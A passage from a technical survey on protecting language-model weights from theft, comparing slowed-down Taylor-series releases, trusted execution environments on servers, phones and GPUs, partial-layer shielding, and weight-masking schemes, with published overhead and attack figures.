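Fragile weights also conflict with how engineers normally prepare models for use. According to Jokar, most competitive research methods for 4-bit compression begin by changing the weights to spread out unusually large values without changing the model's answers. The defences described above also change the weights while preserving the answers, but they do it to make the model harder to round. Jokar's survey does not test whether compression tools would repair a fragile model, and the failed rounding attempts suggest that the standard ones might not. But a customer who could not compress or fine-tune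 the model would be paying for a less adaptable product, while a thief who only wanted to run it would be unaffected.

### Charging the user in speed

A company could release a noisy version of its model for free and sell the accurate one. A thief would get the same free file as everyone else, but this would not matter because that file is meant to be worse than the paid one. But paying customers would have the accurate model on their own machines, where the company would still need to protect it. The free version would also have to stay worse after retraining. Releasing a smaller model would be simpler, because it would not contain a damaged copy of the better one.

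In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang and colleagues propose making the free version slow instead of inaccurate. Under their scheme, TaylorMLP, anyone can test a model on private data, while those who want to use it at scale apply for the original weights. TaylorMLP alters part of a block's MLP, the component that processes each token separately. The original calculation is w·f(z + b), where z is the input, b is a hidden constant, f is an activation function and w is a weight.

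The company chooses a central value z₀ and replaces w and b with a series of coefficients:

θ_n = w · f⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of f. The user sums the terms θ_n(z − z₀)ⁿ from n = 0 to N to approximate w·f(z + b). More terms make the result more accurate but take longer to compute. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks and time per token changed as follows.

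| Highest term, N | Average accuracy | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.440 | 31 |
| 0 | 0.207 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.440 | 134 |
| 8 | 0.441 | 324 |

Mistral-7B needed terms up to N = 8 to come within 0.001 of its original average, which made it 8.7 times slower. The scheme also uses more memory, because it replaces each protected weight with N + 1 coefficients. It protects 1.31 billion weights in Llama-3-8B, so a file with N = 4 would contain about 5.2 billion extra numbers, which would add more than 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

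A thief could also avoid the delay easily, without recovering any of the original weights. The coefficients for N = 2 are the same whether or not the file contains higher terms, so anyone with the N = 8 file can ignore the higher terms. According to the table, the model would then run almost five times faster and lose only 0.007 in average accuracy.

Wang's team tested whether attackers could rebuild the protected weights by setting them to random values and retraining them. After fine-tuning on the benchmark tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 0.078, compared with 0.461 for the original. After distillation, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. But in both tests the team discarded the coefficients, which were the most useful information in the released file.

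Yang and colleagues used the coefficients to recover the weights. Every coefficient in a series contains the same hidden weight w, so dividing one by another cancels w. The ratio depends on only one unknown, z₀ + b, which the attacker can usually find numerically. A single division then gives w.

They tested this attack on six OPT and Llama-2 models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. It recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The few failures came from numerical instability. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost an estimated $0.22. In the Llama-2 models, every protected weight was recovered to within 1%. That error is much smaller than the error from 4-bit rounding, so the recovered Llama-2 models should work almost exactly like the originals.

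Yang's team defined two more demanding security goals. Efficient-inference security means that an attacker cannot get the same answers with less computation than the released file requires, which matches TaylorMLP's aim of keeping unauthorised use slow. Weight-indistinguishability security means that an attacker who sees two models trained on the same data cannot tell which one the company used to make the released file. An attacker who recovers the weights can defeat both goals by running the original model at full speed and comparing its weights with the two candidates, so TaylorMLP fails all three definitions.

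Indistinguishability seems unattainable for any file that everyone can run accurately. An attacker could give the same questions to the released file and both candidate models, then check which candidate's answers match the file's. This test would fail only if the two candidates answered almost identically or the attacker had too little computing power to run them. Efficient-inference security does not have this problem, since a file can produce accurate answers and still run slowly. The attack on TaylorMLP leaves open whether another scheme could achieve efficient-inference security.

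Yang's team recommends that designers state exactly what an attacker should be unable to do, prove that the scheme prevents it if a recognised hard problem is indeed hard, and test the scheme with attacks before release. The company cannot switch files already in circulation to a better scheme, so testing after release is too late to protect them.

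## Keeping layers inside protected hardware

If a released model file runs on its own, anyone who steals it gets the same model as the customer. A company can avoid this by keeping the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The model keeps its full accuracy because the calculation stays the same, but customers give up speed, memory or adaptability.

### Shielding the whole model

The company first has to check that the customer's machine has a genuine TEE running the right software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the usual procedure, remote attestation. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. A verification service compares the measurement with known good values, and the company then releases the key that decrypts the model. This normally happens once, at start-up, so it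 does not slow down individual replies.

The speed of a shielded model depends mostly on whether the TEE includes an accelerator. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) timed a Llama 2 model cut down to four layers on a desktop computer. Generating 50 tokens took 2.9 seconds on the GPU, 22.4 seconds on the CPU and 27.7 seconds inside the CPU's SGX enclave. Moving from the GPU to the CPU made the model 7.8 times slower, while running it inside the enclave added only another 24%.

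Isolation can add even less overhead on newer server processors. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran complete Llama 2 models on Intel chips with built-in circuits for multiplying matrices. SGX added about 5% to 6% overhead compared with the same chip without protection, and TDX, which shields a whole virtual machine, added about 6% to 11%. The 7-billion-weight model produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, fast enough for the hospital's triage service described earlier.

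Larger models did less well. When Chrapek's team spread the work over two processors, overhead rose to between 12% and 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, partly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-weight model needed both processors and missed the 200-millisecond target. For small models with few simultaneous requests, though, a shielded central processor can be cheaper than a confidential GPU, which the team estimated cost up to twice as much per token. The difference disappeared at around 128 simultaneous requests.

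### Shielding a model on a phone

Phones have less memory to spare, and TrustZone can protect only continuous blocks of it. Reserving 8 gigabytes permanently would leave too little for other apps, but finding and filling that much memory for each request would delay the reply. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang and colleagues load the model's layers in the order they are used. While the chip works on one layer, the system finds memory for later layers and decrypts them. The system keeps the first few layers loaded between requests if the phone has memory to spare.

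Wang's team also lets the TEE use the phone's neural processing unit without taking it away from other apps. The ordinary driver has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a security flaw. The team leaves scheduling to that driver and puts only a small driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE. Before starting a protected job, the small driver blocks ordinary software from controlling the chip and checks that no earlier job is still running.

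On three benchmarks, TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with a simple TEE design that used only the central processor. Compared with an unprotected model that also loaded from storage, the first token took 5% to 28% longer on average, and later tokens came 1% to 5% more slowly. When the unprotected model was already in memory, TZ-LLM added 13% to 19% to the wait with 512-token prompts, but in the worst case the overhead reached 8.5 times. A company should therefore measure the delay with prompts as short as its customers' own.

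### GPUs with built-in isolation

NVIDIA's H100 server GPU and some of its Blackwell successors can operate as part of a TEE. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the CPU must support a TEE too. The two chips exchange encrypted data through ordinary memory, and the GPU decrypts it inside its own protected memory. The system usually transfers the weights only once, when the model loads.

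Published measurements of the performance overhead vary widely. Besides Chrapek's team, two groups tested the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports the added delay when requests arrive at a fixed rate. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped several models in and out of one GPU. The most detailed source for Blackwell is Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and NVIDIA has also published figures.

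| GPU | Test | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama2-7B, various loads | 4–8% lower throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral-7B, fixed request rate | about 21% more delay | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, fixed request rate | about 27–30% more delay | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
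| H100 | Several models swapped in and out | 31–41% lower throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | about 3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 1–7.5% lower throughput | NVIDIA |

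Swapping models is slow because the machine has to encrypt and decrypt the weights each time it loads them. A company that gives each model its own GPU avoids most of that delay.

Software explains much of the remaining variation on Blackwell. The GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode, but each instruction from the central processor takes about 12 microseconds longer to send. Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM, a common serving program, sends about 185 such instructions for each round of tokens, which would add 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. In a synthetic test, bundling all the instructions into one reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The standard software used for Qwen3-8B lost time by making the GPU wait after each round while the processor collected the new tokens. A patch that moved this collection into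 the background removed nearly all the delay.

Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so independent tests of well-tuned Blackwell systems would be valuable. But both sources report losses much smaller than the 50-fold slowdown that once made full shielding look impractical. The customer needs to own or rent a suitable GPU, which rules out older models such as the A100.

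### What isolation leaves exposed

A TEE can stop other software from reading the GPU's memory while leaving its contents unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) warn in *CloakLM* that the weights are stored there as plaintext even in confidential mode, so an attacker who could probe the hardware or bypass its firmware might still recover them.

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the B100 does, but they could not test one in confidential mode. A vendor, Tinfoil (2026), lists CPU memory and the links between chips as encrypted, but says the GPU's high-bandwidth memory is not. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but GPU memory is not among the four encrypted boundaries they measured. It therefore seems more likely that the large server GPUs keep data in this memory as plaintext. The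 RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is an exception, because its memory chips are external and NVIDIA says the GPU encrypts its traffic with them.

CloakLM tries to make a raw copy of the memory harder to use. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, which helps a thief find where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the layers, scatters them across physical memory and keeps the map in the trusted software. Jain's team describes the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The method assumes that the company controls the operating system and drivers, as it might on a rented server but not on the bank's own machine. If the model came from a public checkpoint, a thief might be able to reassemble the pieces by matching them to the original, much as the attack in *Game of Arrows* matches shuffled columns.

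Physical attacks on the central processor could do more damage. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the attack can extract the keys that processors use for attestation, which lets an attacker run AI workloads without a TEE while appearing to have one. A company that trusted such a machine would send it the key to the model, and the attacker could then read every weight.

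In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its TEE. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. TZ-LLM, from Wang's team, does not protect against physical attacks on a phone's memory chips, since TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

Some information also leaks during normal use. TZ-LLM reveals the sizes of the model's weight matrices and the duration of each protected job, which may disclose the model's structure but not its weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, reports that the GPU's command messages are encrypted but some of the data used to organise them is not.

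Full shielding therefore protects much better against a dishonest administrator working remotely than against an owner willing to tamper with the machine. If the company fears that the bank itself will steal the weights, it would be safer running the model in a data centre where the bank cannot touch the hardware.

### Shielding only some layers

A company might shield only part of a model because the customer has no confidential GPU or wants to fine-tune the rest. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose which layers to shield. An earlier version, *Position* (January 2025), describes the experiments in detail.

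The attacker in this study can read every exposed layer and knows the architecture of the hidden ones. They fill each gap with a layer of random weights, then train the surrogate on the victim model's answers to 51,000 questions and instructions. The researchers tried training the whole surrogate, training only the replaced layers, and training those layers to reproduce the intermediate values that leave the TEE. They scored each surrogate on 16 benchmarks using a distillation ratio:

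distillation ratio = surrogate's score / victim model's score

A ratio of 100% means the surrogate did as well as the original. The table gives the average ratio over all benchmarks when the attacker trained the whole surrogate.

| Hidden layers | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| First one or two layers | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
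| All layers | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

Protecting the last layer, as some earlier designs did, barely hindered the attack. For Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, hiding the first layer instead reduced the surrogate to the level of one built with every layer hidden, while keeping the same number of weights secret. Surrogates at that level were close to useless, as they scored almost nothing on maths and code, and most of their remaining points came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks. The other two attacks gave similar results on Llama2-70B.

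Early layers are harder for a thief to replace because every later layer depends on their output. If the first layer of Llama2-7B is wrong, the 31 later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the error can grow as it passes through them. An error in the last layer is easier to fix because the thief has to repair only the final step of the calculation.

Huang's team also proves that a simplified transformer, with infinitely many attention layers and no other components, has a critical depth. If the thief replaces one layer before that depth with weights drawn from a continuous random distribution, the output rows for all the tokens almost always end up pointing in the same direction, so the output no longer distinguishes between tokens. Replacing a layer after that depth does not guarantee this effect.

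This theorem is hard to apply to real models. A distribution tightly clustered around the true weights also counts as continuous, so the theorem predicts a collapse even when the thief's copy of the layer is nearly perfect. But real models work well with small errors in every layer, as 4-bit compression shows. The experiments are better evidence for protecting early layers.

### How many layers to protect

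The researchers repeated the attack on Llama2-7B, hiding a different single layer each time. The distillation ratio stayed near 20% when the hidden layer came before the fourteenth, then rose for later layers. They call the layer where protection starts to weaken the "transition layer." In Phi-2, where they hid two layers at a time, only the first pair gave strong protection. A company therefore can't assume that hiding an early layer will protect one model as well as it protects another.

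They then hid progressively more of Llama2-7B, starting with one small matrix in the first layer. The distillation ratio had fallen from 85% to 22% by the time they hid the whole layer. Hiding the entire model gives about 26%, so protecting more layers could hardly make the surrogate worse.

The extra protection made the model harder for customers to adapt. When the team fine-tuned the partly protected model on maths, its accuracy was 29% with one layer hidden and 21% with five. Changing which single layer was hidden made little difference. The number of hidden layers is therefore the main concern for customers, although the choice of layers matters more to the company.

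The resulting method, SOLID, hides layers in order, starting with the first, until the surrogate looks hard enough to train. To avoid running a full attack for each number of hidden layers, it fills those layers with random weights and measures the model's prediction error before any training. It hides the fewest layers for which this error is within 5% of the error with every layer randomised. Across four models, fine-tuning results stayed within 4% of those for a fully open model. On legal tasks, SOLID did 10% better than full shielding for Llama2-70B and 35% better for the 7-billion-weight models.

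SOLID's main weakness is its assumption that a thief starts with random weights. If the model was fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, a thief would replace the hidden first layer with the checkpoint's first layer. Because fine-tuning changes the weights so little, the patched model would probably work well before any training, and it would keep all the fine-tuning in the other layers. SOLID's test could detect this problem if the company filled the hidden layers with public weights instead of random ones.

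SOLID is therefore better suited to a company whose base model is also private. Even then, a determined thief could train on far more than 51,000 examples. Brown's team retrained damaged weights on a billion tokens, and a similar effort might recover much more of a missing layer.

### Choosing components instead of layers

SecureInfer, by Nayan and colleagues, divides each layer into components and assigns each one to an SGX enclave or the GPU, based on how useful it has been in published extraction attacks and how much computing it needs. The enclave holds the attention and feed-forward weights, any LoRA adapters, and the products between tokens. Activation functions and additions run on the GPU.

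On the four-layer test model, SecureInfer took 118 milliseconds per token. This was 2.06 times as long as running the unprotected model on the GPU alone (57 milliseconds), but 4.7 times faster than running the model entirely inside the enclave (554 milliseconds). SecureInfer also used 1.8 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone.

The speed is hard to reconcile with the list of shielded components. Those components account for about 91% of a transformer's computation by the operation counts in *Game of Arrows*, so moving the rest to the GPU should save little time. The paper's abstract describes sending some matrix multiplications to the GPU in encrypted form, which could explain the speed but does not match the list.

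The security test does not show whether the division is safe either. The attacker trained a surrogate only on the victim model's answers and did not use the exposed components. The surrogate's token-by-token agreement with the victim model fell from 82.6% to 56.4% with the defence in place, but the defence included random changes to the outputs, so the result cannot show how much protection came from the choice of components.

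AegisGuard chooses which of a model's LoRA adapters to shield. Wang and colleagues add random noise during training and use reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a score, to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. They use the noise to help choose which adapters to shield, not to disguise the weights. AegisGuard then puts the highest-ranked adapters in the TEE and removes their less useful parts, which reduces computation and data transfer to and from the GPU.

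Surrogates reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the team shielded everything. AegisGuard also responded two to three times faster than earlier partial-shielding methods and used a quarter as much secure memory. These gains are relative to other defences, so a customer would still need to compare AegisGuard with an unprotected model. The ranking also depends on the attacks used to produce it, so a thief with a better attack might find an exposed adapter more useful than the ranking suggests.

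### When the accuracy budget can be zero

A company should first check whether it can shield the whole model within the customer's limits on delay, memory and price. If it can, it has no reason to give up any accuracy to protect the weights. For example, a hospital might need a new token every 50 milliseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode raised the time per token for a 120-billion-weight model from 12.4 to 12.7 milliseconds, an increase the hospital would barely notice.

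The risk that a TEE fails does not justify adding permanent noise to the weights, since the noise would degrade the model for customers as much as for a thief who broke in. A thief can still train on the answers of a fully shielded model, but noise in the weights is a poor remedy for that too, because it makes the answers worse for everyone.

Adaptability can still be a reason to reject full shielding. The company could restore some of it by putting a fine-tuning program inside the TEE, so that customers supply their own data and use the adapted model without seeing its weights. Customers would still have to accept the company's choice of training methods, and could not take the adapted weights to another supplier. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added 10% to 13% to the cost of training on eight B200s.

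If full shielding is too slow or the customer lacks the hardware for it, the company can disguise the weights before sending them to an ordinary GPU and have the TEE restore the exact result, so it doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy yet.

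## Masking the weights and removing the mask in protected hardware

An additive mask adds a secret matrix R to the real weights W. The GPU multiplies the input X by W + R, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) subtracts XR to recover XW.

For example, if the input is 2, the weight is 0.3 and the mask is 5, the GPU receives a weight of 5.3 and returns 10.6. The TEE subtracts 2 × 5 and gets 0.6, which is the input times the real weight.

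The TEE must not reveal the restored result, XW, because a device owner who collected enough pairs of X and XW could solve for W with ordinary linear algebra. The TEE therefore carries out the next light operation, such as normalisation, itself, and many schemes also disguise X before sending it out.

### The dense-mask dilemma

The safest choice for R is a matrix of independent random numbers that are much larger than the weights. A thief would learn very little about a weight from its masked value, and the other masked values would not help. But Zhou and colleagues call this mask "self-defeating" because removing it takes the TEE as much work as calculating XW.

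The TEE cannot do this work in advance, since X depends on what the customer types. It also has to store the mask. Xiong's team notes that secure memory on small devices is typically limited to 128 megabytes, while the masks for a model with 7 billion weights could take several gigabytes. The processor would have to repeatedly move pieces of the mask in and out of secure memory. Generating the mask from a short key each time would save memory, but the TEE would still have to do all the multiplications.

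The table compares the work needed to remove this mask and several simpler ones from a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, matching the width of Llama-3-8B.

| Mask | Masked weights | Multiplications per token | Share of XW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense random | W + R | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Sparse, changing 1% of weights | W + S | 167,772 | 1% |
| Low rank, r = 8 | W + ABᵀ | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| Low rank, r = 512 | W + ABᵀ | 4,194,304 | 25% |
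| Column scaling | WD | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| Column shuffling | WΠ | 0 | 0% |

### Changing a few important weights

A sparse mask S is zero almost everywhere, so the TEE only has to correct for the few weights the mask changes. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) showed that altering 275 of the more than 11 million weights in ResNet-18, an image recognition network, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing among the dataset's ten categories.

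NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning to find the parts of the network that matter most, then changes weights there to cause as many errors as possible. It keeps the new values within the network's normal range so that they are hard to spot. To save secure memory, it only alters weights that were already close to one chosen value. The TEE stores that value and the positions of the altered weights, and uses the value in place of each one. Paying customers therefore get a very close approximation of the original network.

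*DistShield* describes a later scheme that also works on language models. The scheme changes 0.013% of the weights, about a million in a model with 8 billion, to values that fit the usual distribution. The paper reports that this made model-stealing attacks ten times less accurate and added 11% to the TEE's computing time.

A sparse mask leaves almost all of the private weights readable. A thief who finds the altered weights may be able to repair them with the public checkpoint or a little training.

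### Low-rank masks and the 2r/n rule

A low-rank mask changes every weight using a small set of secret numbers. The company chooses two narrow matrices, A and B, each with n rows and r columns, and uses R = ABᵀ as the mask, where r is the mask's rank.

The TEE never has to write out the full mask. It multiplies X by A, then multiplies the result by Bᵀ. For each token, either step takes nr multiplications, compared with n² for XW:

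cost of removing the mask / cost of XW = 2nr / n² = 2r/n

At n = 4,096, removing a rank-8 mask takes 0.39% as much computation as the original calculation, and removing a rank-512 mask takes 25%. Removing the mask takes as much computation as the original calculation at r = n/2, or 2,048. Above that rank, the TEE would do less work by multiplying by the real weights.

The TEE is so much slower than the GPU that customers would find the delay from removing the mask unacceptable long before the rank reached n/2. If nearly all of the 112-fold slowdown that Xiong's team reports for full shielding comes from linear layers, removing a rank-512 mask would take about 28 times as long as an unprotected run, and removing a rank-8 mask would take about 0.44 times as long. The rank could be no higher than 18 for removal to take less time than an unprotected run. These estimates are rough because part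 of the 112-fold slowdown comes from running out of secure memory, which a small mask would avoid.

LoRO, proposed by Xiong's team, builds low-rank masks for every layer from a few shared factors. If a model had 224 linear layers, as Llama-3-8B does, and each were 4,096 by 4,096, separate masks would take 29 megabytes at rank 8 and 1.9 gigabytes at rank 512, with 16 bits per number. The team reports that reusing factors cut the memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. But reuse also makes the layers' secrets related, so a thief who worked out one mask might learn something about the others.

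The team claims that a model protected with LoRO takes 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. In its tests, surrogate models were 0.94 times as accurate as those built without the weights, compared with 3.37 times as accurate under the best earlier defence.

### Removing the strongest part of the weights

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) takes the low-rank part from the model itself instead of generating it at random. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions and ranks them by how much each contributes. The company removes the strongest few, usually four, and ships what remains. On the customer's device, secret keys in the TEE and an altered LoRA adapter supply the missing part.

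Without the missing part, Llama 3's perplexity rose by 8,793, and GPT-2 repeated the same few characters. With the keys, perplexity matched the original to three decimal places. But the keys restore the model only together with its adapter. A customer therefore never gets the base model alone but can use the combined model for the task the adapter was trained for, which would suit a bank that only wanted a loan model.

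The team also measured how the rank affects speed, using part of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a smartphone.

| Rank removed | Extra operations | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.22% |
| 16 | 1.60% | 19.0% |
| 64 | 6.41% | 28.1% |

The number of operations grew in proportion to the rank, as the 2r/n formula predicts, but the time did not. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the jump in time at rank 16 came from the phone's fast memory filling up or from matrix sizes that its software handled badly. The test ran in an ordinary Android benchmarking app, so it probably leaves out the time needed to move data into and out of a TEE. If the phone applied the keys outside the TEE, its owner could read them.

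### Scaling and shuffling columns

The company can also multiply each column of W by a secret number. In matrix notation this gives WD, where D has the secret numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The TEE then divides each column of the result by that column's secret number, which takes one operation per column.

TSQP, a scheme published in 2025, builds on this idea for quantised models, which store weights as small integers and a scale factor. The GPU gets the weights divided by the scale factor, and the TEE multiplies the GPU's result by that factor. A thief could compare the divided weights with the public checkpoint, so TSQP first retrains the model to make the two less similar. Wang and colleagues found that TSQP took only 1% longer than splitting the work without a mask. Most of the company's extra work is in the retraining, which can't make the weights very different without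 reducing the model's accuracy.

An older scheme, SOTER, multiplies a whole matrix by one secret number and keeps a random 20% of the layers inside the TEE. Those layers account for most of its overhead. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for Llama-3-8B, the TEE performs about 20% of the model's operations under SOTER.

Shuffling columns needs no arithmetic. The GPU receives the columns in a secret order, and the TEE puts the results back in order. *TransLinkGuard* uses different orders in neighbouring layers, so the TEE has to rearrange the output of one layer before the next can use it. This takes little computation but many transfers between the TEE and the GPU.

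CoreGuard avoids most of these transfers by letting the model pass the secret order along. Let π be the matrix that reorders the columns of the input, and πᵀ the matrix that reverses it. The company reorders the rows of the weights that receive the input, so the GPU calculates

(Xπ)(πᵀW) = XW

Anyone who supplies X in its normal order gets nonsense. The company also reorders the columns of each block's output weights, so the output is already in the order the next block needs. The TEE therefore has to apply the secret order only once per pass through the model.

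Li's team placed the protection halfway through the model because a thief would then have to rebuild half the model, whereas retraining a single layer might undo protection near the start or end. But the layers before the halfway point stay in their original form, so a thief can copy them.

In the team's tests, the locked model got every question wrong when run without the TEE. When attackers fine-tuned it on the full training set for a task of their own, their surrogates averaged 1.17 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 9.58 times for an unprotected model.

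The attacker in that black-box test knew the model's architecture but had no public weights to start from, so the test is fair for a company whose base model is private. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the bank's loan model, because a thief could keep the readable first half, including its fine-tuning, and take the second half from the public checkpoint.

### Combining several masks

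Masks can be applied one after another, and the TEE removes them in reverse order. The costs add up, so a combination of cheap masks is still cheap. Zhou and colleagues show that every combination of the four kinds above can be written as

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D the column scaling and Π the shuffle.

ArrowCloak, introduced by Wang and colleagues, combines the last three. It first creates a secret column v by adding together random multiples of the model's own columns. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

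pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and shuffles the columns. Scaling and shuffling alone leave each column pointing in its original direction, which a thief can match to the public checkpoint. Adding v turns the column away from that direction.

The mask has rank 1 because every column is a multiple of the same v, so the TEE calculates Xv once and subtracts the right multiple of it for each column. Including undoing the scaling, this takes about 3n multiplications per token, or 0.07% of the original calculation at n = 4,096.

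Wang's team reports that ArrowCloak reduced overhead by a factor of 2.83, the average from three comparisons of total running time with a fully shielded model. The speedup was only 2.40 times for the smallest model, compared with 3.6 times for GPT2-XL, because GPUs save more time on larger matrices.

The team also claims that ArrowCloak protects weights 6.5 times better than earlier schemes. Surrogates built from ArrowCloak's weights were 10% more accurate than the black-box result, compared with 65% for the best earlier scheme. These results came from an attack designed for shuffling and scaling. Zhou's team later recovered nearly the full accuracy with an attack that also removes low-rank masks.

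Zhou's team proposed another kind of mask in response. Each column on the GPU is a mixture of two real columns, and the rows are mixed the same way. The company chooses the mixtures so that the TEE can undo them with a few multiplications per column. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with this scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak, so the extra mixing did not make the prototype slower overall.

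### Why cheap masks can still be slow

Counting multiplications understates the running time these schemes add. At the width of GPT2-Base, removing ArrowCloak's mask takes about 0.4% as many multiplications as the layer itself, but Wang and colleagues found that removing it took 41% of the total running time, while all the GPU's work took 16%. The TEE runs on a slower processor and has to read and rewrite every result, even when it does little arithmetic on each one.

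Moving data can add just as much overhead. Li and colleagues calculated how much data must pass between the TEE and the GPU when Llama-3-8B processes 128 tokens. The last column is based on their figure for the transfer rate on phones, about 1 gigabyte per second.

| Scheme | Transfers | Data moved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet, which masks every linear layer | 448 | 1.3 GB | 1.3 seconds |
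| TransLinkGuard | 155 | 636 MB | 0.64 seconds |
| CoreGuard | 5 | 20.5 MB | 0.02 seconds |

The team treats this as the delay for each new token, which would make a 100-token reply take minutes. That overstates the delay for most chat software, which keeps its results for earlier tokens and processes only the new one. The wait before the first token would be as long as the table shows, but each later token would involve 1/128 as much data. For ShadowNet, transferring that data would take about 10 milliseconds, plus a short delay to start each of the 448 transfers.

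Some schemes, including LoRO and ArrowCloak, also replace their masks from time to time so that an attacker cannot keep collecting information about the same one. For each replacement, the TEE has to build a new masked copy of every matrix and send it to the GPU. At 1 gigabyte per second, sending 8 billion 16-bit weights would take 16 seconds. A company could do this while the device was idle, but it would be too slow to do between words of a reply.

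### When subtraction leaves an error

In exact arithmetic, subtracting XR removes the mask completely. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a large mask leaves too few digits to represent the weight accurately.

Between 128 and 256, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers. If a weight is 0.7 and its mask is 150, the GPU stores 151 instead of 150.7. When the TEE removes the mask, the weight behaves as if it were 1.

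Since bfloat16 rounding errors can reach 0.4%, a mask 100 times larger than the weights can leave an error of about 40% of a typical weight, though most errors are smaller. The next table shows the estimated typical error for masks that follow a bell curve, in bfloat16 and two other common formats.

| Mask size, relative to weights | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.00001% |
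| 10 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 17% | 2% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 170% | 21% | 0.003% |

The earlier estimate put the error from 4-bit rounding at 11.5% of a typical weight. According to the linearity formula from Malinovskii's team, the increase in perplexity grows with the square of the error. In bfloat16, a mask 100 times larger than the weights would therefore raise perplexity about twice as much as 4-bit rounding does, and a mask 10 times larger would raise it only 2% as much. A mask 1,000 times larger would make the model useless.

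Rounding the GPU's output to bfloat16 adds a second error of about the same size, because XW + XR is also about 100 times larger than XW. The GPU can return its output in float32 instead, but this doubles the data sent to the TEE. Storing the masked weights in float32 as well would remove nearly all of the error, but would take twice as much GPU memory and slow the multiplication.

The risk comes mainly from large additive masks, such as those in LoRO and ArrowCloak. Shuffling the weights doesn't change their values. Scaling rounds each weight once, typically by 0.2%, and scaling by powers of two avoids even this error. LoREnc removes the largest part of the weights, so the numbers that remain are smaller.

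ArrowCloak's mask can become large unintentionally. Randomly chosen columns of a weight matrix are almost perpendicular, so the sum of n of them is about √n times as long as each one. At n = 4,096, v would be 64 times as long as a normal column. If pᵢ and qᵢ were about equal, the typical error in bfloat16 would be 11%, as much as 4-bit rounding causes. The company would have to choose smaller multiples or use a more precise format.

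Papers that claim "no accuracy loss" should therefore state the number format and mask size. Ahn's team tested LoREnc in float32, where rounding is rarely a problem. Li and colleagues compared four models on four tasks with and without CoreGuard. Accuracy was identical in 11 of the 16 cases, and the largest change was a drop from 29.0% to 28.5% for Llama-3-8B on medical questions. All the scores on that task are multiples of half a percentage point, so the drop may come from a single question out of 200.

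CoreGuard attributes these changes to floating-point error, which is plausible because its method makes the GPU add up the same products in a different order, and this can alter the last digit of a sum. But CoreGuard adds nothing to most of the weights, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of a large additive mask. A company considering such a mask should measure accuracy at several mask sizes, in the format its customers will use.

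### Choosing the size of the noise

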